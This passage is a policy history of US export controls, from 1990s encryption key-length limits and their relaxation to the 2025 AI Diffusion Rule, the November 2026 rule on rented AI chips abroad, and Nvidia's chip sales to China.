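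A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, which multiplies the work of searching by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. To search all the 56-bit keys in 15 days, an attacker would have needed 65,536 of the student's machines, costing about $5.4 billion. But the committee estimated that computers of a given price doubled in speed every 18 months, and each doubling offsets one extra bit. Special hardware offsets the extra bits faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

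The 1992 terms also limited public keys in exportable software to 512 bits, which caused trouble much later. Before two computers can exchange encrypted data, they have to agree on a secret key, and they often do so with a different kind of cipher that uses a much longer public key. The lengths of the two keys are not comparable, because an attacker can break a public key by solving a mathematical problem, without trying every value. The committee considered a public key of about 1,024 bits appropriate for protecting even a 56-bit secret key.

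### From banks to web browsers

The exemption for banks made sense when banks were the main civilian customers for encryption, because the government could withhold strong encryption from nearly everyone else and do little commercial harm. That changed as shops, manufacturers and their customers began to do business over the internet. They too sent card numbers and contracts, but the exemption was for banks. By 1995 the government had allowed at least one company to export strong encryption for online commerce, but only for a small part of each message.

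Business software changed in the same way. Companies bought Lotus Notes, for example, so that staff could work together on shared documents. Few wanted it for its encryption, but the National Research Council judged that the product would not have been viable without encryption. According to one market forecast, the number of people using group-work software would grow by about 74 per cent a year between 1993 and 1998.

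Export rules weakened the encryption Americans used domestically, even though the law put no limit on it. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and most found it cheaper to support one version of a product than two. Netscape made two versions of its browser, but far more Americans used the weak one, which was free to download, than the strong one, which was sold in shops. Microsoft was preparing to ship its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Domestic customers could replace this with something stronger, but the committee expected that many would not take the trouble.

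The restrictions also made American companies less secure abroad. At one multinational's customer support office in China, intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had made it hard to use there because a Chinese company owned the site. Another firm wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials told it that approval would be a formality, but it had still not received approval after more than a year.

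Most of these losses came from encryption going unused, and they fell partly on people the controls were meant to protect. They are also hard to see, because a customer may never find out that a thief has read their data.

### The case for delay

Senior intelligence officials who spoke to the committee accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread and reduce their ability to read foreign communications. They wanted the controls to postpone that decline. The controls also gave them information, because companies had to explain to the government how an encryption product worked before exporting it.

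Some evidence suggested that the controls had delayed the spread of encryption abroad. Much of the traffic that American agencies intercepted was still unencrypted, and few foreign firms offered software with encryption built in. American firms accounted for over half of world sales in information technology, so restricting them affected what most of the world used. The Federal Bureau of Investigation said the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States too. Software companies complained of this effect, but the Bureau had reason to welcome it because it worried about criminals who encrypted their messages.

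The National Research Council accepted that the controls had appreciably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. But it could not tell how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from customers who did not yet care about security, since Americans made little use of encryption either. It noted that the major powers had their own ciphers, which were unbreakable in practice, and that the hostile governments that most interested American intelligence were the least likely to have qualms about pirating software.

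The delay therefore mattered most for people who used whatever software came with their computers. Some of them were worthwhile intelligence targets, because a careless official's or criminal's messages are easier to read than a careful one's, but most were ordinary customers. The agencies gained years of access, though nobody outside them can say what they learned.

### How the National Research Council weighed it

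Congress ordered the study in the 1994 defence authorisation bill, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996), and the committee published it on 30 May 1996. Thirteen of its sixteen members had clearance to see classified material. They concluded that the classified details mattered in particular cases but were not essential to the general policy debate, so people without clearance could judge it too.

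The committee argued that strong encryption would spread in the long run whatever Washington did, so if the controls were relaxed, the agencies would lose only the access they would have had in the meantime. It did not put a money value on that lost intelligence. If the controls stayed, foreign companies might use the same period to establish themselves. A business that had installed one company's software across its network would find it expensive to switch, so an early loss of customers could last.

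The National Research Council also argued that encryption serves security as well as privacy and commerce, because it protects trade secrets from spies and power grids from saboteurs. It also said the government would find it easier to keep up with commercial encryption if American companies supplied it. American buyers would be safer too, because a foreign government might press its own companies to sell them deliberately weakened products.

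It recommended that the government gradually relax the controls but keep some of them. Products with 56-bit keys that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had published in the 1970s, should be easy to export if their makers gave the government full technical specifications in confidence. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust, and officials would raise the permitted key length as computers improved.

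That argument depends on the forecast that strong encryption would spread anyway. The forecast was good, but the agencies had largely conceded it. The dispute was over how much a year of delay was worth, and the committee relied on judgement to answer that. It was less accurate about how long DES would last. It thought 56 bits would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could mount a brute-force search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine appeared two years later. An exporter that had adopted the committee's threshold in 1996 would soon have needed another relaxation of the controls.

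### What the industry said it lost

Software and computer companies put forward several estimates of what the controls cost them. The National Research Council collected those made before 1996. The figures for the last estimate are in press reports that Gillogly (1998) and McCullagh (1998) circulated by email, in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* and *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* respectively.

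| Who published the estimate | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, from another association's survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue "at risk" because firms could not sell DES-strength software worldwide | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue exposed in 2000: encryption products | $3–6 billion |
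| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue exposed in 2000: computer systems sold with them | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Losses to the United States over five years | $35–96 billion, or up to $140 billion with the cost of a system for storing spare keys |

The first three bodies all represented companies that wanted the controls lifted. The Computer Systems Policy Project, for instance, was a group of thirteen large firms, including IBM and AT&T. The 1998 study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the industry.

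The estimates differ so much mainly because analysts count different things. If a foreign bank rejects an American computer system because its encryption is too weak, the seller loses the sale of the whole system, although encryption might account for a tiny part of the price. Counting only specialised security products gives a market of several hundred million dollars a year, while counting everything that might contain encryption gives many tens of billions. The committee could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100 and considered it too wide to guide policy.

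Even individual lost sales were hard to count. As with reactors, a buyer who never approached an American firm left no record, and one who chose a rival might not say why, so the $160 million of known losses may be too low. The largest figures overstate losses because they count revenue that was only at risk. Newspapers still reported the $60 billion as a loss.

*Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000), an analysis for Congress, cites a 1995 study that estimated the exports lost to all American export controls together at $10 billion to $40 billion. The Computer Systems Policy Project's upper figure for encryption alone was 50% higher than the top of that range. That is hard to believe, even though the market was growing and the two figures are five years apart.

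Lost sales also overstate the damage to the economy. Elwell suggested that the economic loss from export controls was between 5 and 35 per cent of lost sales. If the Economic Strategy Institute's figures were all lost exports, the cost to the economy would have been between $1.8 billion and $34 billion over five years. Elwell warned that slower innovation might add to the loss, though economists disagreed about whether trade barriers slowed innovation.

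The industry probably lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the sum would have grown with online commerce. Claims that go much further are poorly supported. The estimates mostly cover sellers, so they are little help in judging how much weak encryption harmed its users.

### The retreat

President Clinton moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods in November 1996. He gave several reasons in a White House memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), including the "increasingly widespread use" of encryption to protect private data and the value of the market to the American economy. He came close to arguing that his own government's controls were unsustainable because encryption had such broad civilian benefits.

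Clinton did not lift the controls, however. Exporters had wanted the move to the Commerce Department partly because the department normally had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, removed that obligation for encryption, declaring that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. The Justice Department gained a vote in licensing disputes. Anyone who put encryption software on the internet also counted as an exporter unless they took precautions against foreign downloads, which was hard to do when they could not tell who was copying it.

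Until 1998 the administration supported strong encryption only with "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The administration used the remaining controls to bargain, offering easier export terms to companies that built in key recovery. Privacy advocates objected that the police would have too much access, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that American officials might be able to open.

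Meanwhile, the controls were being challenged in court. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that the same programs on a computer disk were a "defense article" and needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech protected by the First Amendment. Clinton's order addressed this argument by stating that the government controlled software for what it does, not for any information it conveys. A federal appeals panel nevertheless ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they could rule.

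Foreign competition was growing too, though less than the critics claimed. One security firm had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that foreign products were at least as good as American ones. But the firm that made the count had obtained fewer than a tenth of the foreign products in its survey. When the National Research Council read the manuals for some of them, it found elementary mistakes, such as a program that accepted a single-character key, though American products were not clearly safer. Still, critics could point to an early stage of induced substitution: the German company Brokat had become a leading supplier of strong encryption while its American rivals could not offer it abroad.

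The government gave way in steps. In September 1998 it allowed exports of strong encryption to protect information in finance, health care and online commerce, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). A year later it announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to nearly all private customers. CIOL, a technology news site, reported at the time that pressure from industry lobbyists was hampering the Democrats' campaign for the 2000 elections. It also quoted John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, as saying that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies strongly supported the change because the armed forces depended on computer networks and were "just as vulnerable in Cyberspace as anyone".

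The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Commerce Secretary William Daley said they adjusted policy to "marketplace realities", according to the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000). Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export a product of any key length to private customers, usually after a single technical review. If the Bureau had not objected within 30 days, they could start selling. They could also export widely sold retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post open-source code without any review if they told the Bureau where they had posted it.

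Companies still needed a licence to sell other encryption products to foreign governments, and the embargo on seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries. The agencies kept the technical review, which still gave them much of the information that licensing had provided. But they stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the general public abroad, which they had kept trying to do for roughly four years after Doligez broke a 40-bit key.

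It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because commercial need, foreign supply and the risk of defeat in court were all growing at the same time, and software was easy to copy from the start. The wide use of encryption did not end the controls quickly, but it made each exemption an argument for the next, because every industry that moved online could ask for the exemption banks already had.

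### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

Programmers had built the weak ciphers into web software so that a browser or server with strong encryption could still communicate with an exported one. After 2000 there was little need for these ciphers, but much of the software kept them for compatibility.

In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that arose from leftover support for export-grade encryption. With either flaw, an attacker who could interfere with a connection might trick a browser and a website into using a 512-bit export-grade key, even though both could handle much stronger ones. Such keys were cheap to break by then, and the attacker could then read or alter the traffic. Companies had to update browsers and servers around the world. Some US government websites were among those at risk from FREAK.

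## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the narrower rule of November 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the United States tried to limit the spread of advanced AI by restricting how much computing power each country could buy, much as it had limited encryption exports by key length. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs controls on dual-use exports, published a "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and for small or trusted buyers.

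BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. A different rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for far fewer countries but also controls who may use the chips after a foreign data centre has installed them.

### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted buyers into three groups by country, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Those in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy as many chips as they wanted. Officials would normally refuse licences to buyers in Macau and 23 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, wherever the companies operated. Buyers in all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, needed a licence, and most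 of what they bought counted towards a national cap.

Ten of the 18 allies listed in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) are members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the middle group with India, Israel and Singapore.

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The default cap for a country was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The table converts the other limits in the same way.

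| Limit | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: what one buyer could order in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: default cap for a middle-group country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: highest cap for a country that gave Washington security commitments | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: what an approved data-centre company from the middle group could install | More than 4.7 billion | More than 300,000 |
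| November 2026 rule: what a data centre can supply to customers from China and other embargoed countries without a licence | 12 million | 760 |

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Chips typically run at around 40 per cent of their rated speed during training. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 760 would take more than ten years. A country at its default cap could therefore have trained a model of that size, but it would have needed all its chips for about two months.

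Because the cap counted computing power, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap equaled only about 22,000 of them. Faster computers made 40-bit encryption keys useless for protecting customers, and they would have made a fixed cap on computing more restrictive, because developers would have wanted more computing each year.

### What the rule left to civilian users

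The officials who wrote the rule gave some weight to civilian benefits. In their background discussion, they predicted that advanced AI would improve access to health care, education and food, and warned of cyberattacks and human rights violations, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). They intended to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted certain security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025). Eisenhower had similarly offered access to nuclear power in return for safeguards.

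The exception for small orders protected the largest number of buyers. The White House said at the time that most chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. These orders did not count towards the national cap.

Large data-centre companies could apply for approval as "validated end users". A company from the United States or a close ally could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's whole default cap. A company from a middle-group country could apply for a narrower approval, country by country.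 Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that this approval would give one company over six times the computing power otherwise available to its entire country.

The licence requirement for models applied only to the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A company in Warsaw could still have used a closed American model over the internet, because it would have received only the model's answers. The control affected developers who wanted to install their best models on foreign servers much more than it affected their customers. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 was the first licence requirement to restrict a model that people were already using.

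Most people in the middle group would probably have lost little access to AI at first. They could have bought small numbers of chips, rented more from American companies, and used American models online. The main losers would have been local firms that wanted several thousand chips of their own. Hughes Hubbard & Reed called the arrangement a "global rationing system" and warned that companies without approval would have to race each other for the national quota. This would have favoured early applicants, who may not have had the best use for the chips.

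Renting also makes a country dependent on its supplier. Many governments now want AI sovereignty, meaning AI that no foreign government can switch off. A data centre owned by an American company does not provide that. Brazil rejected American offers of enriched uranium in 1977 for a similar reason.

### The objections and the withdrawal

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. It argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that it was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also divided the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely between members.

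Nvidia said the rule threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide. Oracle, which rents out computing from data centres in many countries, predicted that Chinese suppliers would gain much of the market. Both companies stood to lose sales. Oracle's prediction was premature, because Chinese chipmakers could not yet meet demand at home, let alone in 120 other countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), said they still could not in November 2026. But data centres take years to plan, so a government that expected its quota to run out had a reason to look for other suppliers early.

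Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry, partners and allies had been protesting the rule.

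The withdrawal of the caps is the best evidence so far for the claim that broad denial of AI is unsustainable, because the government itself cited commercial and diplomatic harm. But the caps had not yet blocked any chip purchases, so all of that harm was predicted. A new president had also taken office, and new administrations often discard rules issued late in their predecessor's term. Nobody can tell whether the caps would have survived under a president who supported them.

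### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. During that time, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened. New data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers over the internet.

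From October 2023 exporters could not send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS had not spelled out whether this covered chips in a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company rented. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had even become unclear whether sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that they did, which closed a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier, according to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

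The best-known buyer in the region was Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Even at $40,000 a chip, that would buy 120,000 chips, more than the default caps of two middle-group countries combined. American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed helped customers evade the export controls. The company denies diverting chips to China.

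Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The case became a political scandal in autumn 2026, when press reports alleged a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and BIS released its new rule a few days later. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* notes that the new controls do not mention Megaspeed and address a wider problem, but the timing suggests that the scandal at least hastened them.

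If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, Megaspeed could hardly have grown so fast without seeking approval and accepting American conditions. This counts in favour of the caps, though their critics in 2025 tended to leave it out. But the caps would have restricted about 120 countries to stop a trade that took place mainly in a few of them.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border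 Crossing* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of about 750. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s all year would cost about $17 million. A customer renting that many chips might be training a model, but it might also be a retailer running a chatbot for its shoppers.

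The headquarters test ignores that difference. Its advantage is that an exporter can usually find out where a customer has its head office, but can rarely know what the customer will do with a chip. However, the test covers many harmless users. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but the test appears to cover it because its majority owner, Geely, has its headquarters in China. Kot described American officials losing confidence that they could tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. The new rule applies the same reasoning to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

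The restriction also covers a customer with no Chinese owner if it rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company or supply it with one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that computing counts as being "for" the Chinese company. Suppliers must therefore ask a foreign data centre what it knows about its customers' owners. If it cannot or will not answer, they must presume that it serves restricted customers. "Colocation" companies, which rent out space and power for other people's machines, may not know who ultimately uses those machines.

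BIS made one exception based on use. It requires a report but no licence for computing that a customer uses only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to shoppers or videos to social media users. The Commerce Department said that these systems do not pose the same risk to national security. This is an attempt at separability, but the same chips can train a language model, so BIS depends on the data centre to say truthfully what the chips are used for. The exemption resembles the one that banks had for encryption. Makers of translation, medical imaging or fraud detection software could argue that their systems are just as harmless.

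A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS named these five countries because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval.

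Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold to restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The explanation that BIS published with the rule is a greater worry for some of them. In it, BIS asserts that its 2023 wording already covered chips in a foreign data centre if a restricted company bought them or used more than half of the computing. BIS invites companies that broke the law under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. BIS's reading resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which Schmidt and others criticised because it reopened agreements that buyers had relied on.

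The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also lack the authority to regulate rented computing. It had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

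### Who pays for the new rule

Malaysia probably has the most to lose in South-East Asia. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and has approved 117 projects. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points. In an economy of roughly $500 billion, that is about $1 billion. CIMB's worst case assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction.

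The loss would be noticeable but small beside growth of about 5 per cent a year, and it would mostly be sales lost by Malaysian suppliers. An analyst at another Malaysian firm, MBSB Research, told The Straits Times (*Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026) that the risk was concentrated in facilities with many advanced chips, particularly those with Chinese customers. He thought ordinary cloud and business data centres were less exposed. Malaysians who use AI at work should therefore notice little, at least while American companies keep supplying it.

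The Malaysian government has been conciliatory. Its trade minister told data centres to comply and said the rule gave investors clear direction, and the government plans to make operators declare the controlled chips they hold. But its cooperation has limits. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim discussed a separate American condition, that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted it but refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

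Singapore said that it was studying the measure and wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Its government had already complained that American investigators gave it little help with its own inquiry into Megaspeed and related companies. Local and other non-American operators in Singapore need licences under the rule, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. A Singaporean hospital that cannot get its own chips quickly can rent them from one of these three, so it loses less than the licence requirement suggests, but the local data-centre company that might have served it loses the business.

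This changes who has reason to oppose the control. American software companies fought the encryption rules together because foreign rivals stood to gain from them. The November rule hurts Nvidia, which lobbied against it, but American cloud companies may win customers in the five countries, although they will have to turn away large Chinese customers. An industry with divided interests is less likely to campaign for repeal. The rule also has supporters in Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule as an important step in keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

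The rule most directly limits Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips. The economist Haishi Li told Pak that it makes these chips more expensive for them and will slow their innovation, but that it is "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who now have the home market to themselves. Triolo said that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and that domestic supply might start to catch up in 2027. If it does, the rule will have caused a limited delay and helped a rival industry grow. Meanwhile, the US government was licensing limited sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, to China itself.

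### What BIS dropped and what it kept

The November rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Where chips need a licence** | Everywhere, with an exception for 18 allies | Five named countries and the United Arab Emirates, as well as countries under older controls |
| **National caps** | 50,000 H100s by default in the middle group | None |
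| **Small orders** | No licence up to 1,700 H100s a year | Exception removed |
| **Computing that restricted companies rent abroad** | No specific threshold | Licence above 760 H100s |
| **Weights of closed models** | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | No licence |

This clearly helps most of the former middle group. A Polish or Portuguese company can again buy as many chips as it can afford, provided it does not rent too many to restricted customers. But small buyers in the five named countries are worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. A university in São Paulo could have ordered up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but now it needs one for any covered chip.

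BIS kept an exception for companies that develop, produce or store chips. It also kept its claim to control advanced chips that factories abroad make with American technology, wherever the chips are going. Without that claim, the United States could not control most of the chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The November rule also tightens the conditions for such factories. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers from countries such as Israel unless BIS has already approved them.

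The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Lind and Mastanduno would expect the list to grow, since in their account selective regimes tend to expand. If the diversion of chips moves from Malaysia to India, for example, BIS will have to choose between tolerating it and extending the licence requirement there. Each extension would bring the rule closer to the one the same administration abandoned in 2025.

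## Chip sales to China: lost revenue against a rival's progress

The October 2022 control on selling the most advanced AI chips to China is still in force after more than four years and a change of president. The AI Diffusion Rule and its successor both supplemented it. The US government has twice relaxed the control for weaker chips. Each time, Nvidia sold far fewer of these chips to China than it had hoped, because the Chinese government discouraged or blocked the purchases.

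Opponents of the control predicted that losing sales in China would leave American chipmakers with less money for research, and that Chinese rivals would grow in their place. The prediction about research money looks wrong so far, but the one about rivals is much harder to judge.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent deal

Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips, including the H20, that it could still sell in China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had promised to buy. It expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

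The $15 billion total of these three figures counts some of the loss twice, because the lost sales would have paid for the chips that Nvidia wrote off. Lost sales came to about $10.5 billion over the two quarters, or roughly a tenth of the revenue the company would otherwise have had. It recovered little by selling the chips elsewhere. By the end of July it had sold about $650 million of H20s outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025).

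In August 2025 the White House changed course and announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue, a deal that divided Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The government would have received $1.2 billion on quarterly sales of $8 billion. The payment did not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military, so the deal was hard to reconcile with a control that Washington had justified on security grounds.

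The government did not collect much. At the end of August, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that officials had published no regulation to put the deal into effect. Executives said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had licences, but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. The company thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, but the large orders never came, and its revenue under those licences was about $60 million.

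### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling this older design while withholding newer ones could slow China's drive for independence and preserve the American lead. Officials could not separate chips by use, so they tried to separate them by age. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

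Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the terms BIS set in January 2026 for chip sales to China. A seller could ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips as it sold to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips also passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff.

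Many in Congress thought even this went too far. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that six senators from both parties had already introduced a bill to refuse licences, for at least 30 months, for any chip more powerful than those China could then buy. A year later, senators from both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing. The committee's Republican chairman said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lobbying by software companies helped to end the encryption controls in the 1990s. Nvidia is far larger than any of those companies was, but the pressure in Congress has mostly been for tighter controls.

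Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in August 2026 Nvidia reported that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. By November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amounted to twelve times the AI Diffusion Rule's default cap for a whole country.

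| Quarter ended | Nvidia's total revenue | Sales of H20 or H200-class chips to China | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion, before the licence requirement | 10% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None | 0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 2% |

Beijing had several reasons to refuse the chips. Its officials wondered whether they were safe, because people in Washington had discussed building back doors and remote "kill switches" into Nvidia's products to combat smuggling, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain any. Beijing also wanted to keep its home market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese chips too. Beijing also had reason to doubt the supply, because between April and August 2025 Washington had cut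 off the H20 and then offered it again for a fee. It would have been unwise to let Chinese industry depend on American chips after that.

Once Beijing began to block imports of chips that Chinese internet companies wanted, Nvidia's lost sales were no longer due to the American control alone. Beijing evidently values independence from American suppliers more than the computing power its companies are forgoing, at least for now.

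### Nvidia's research budget

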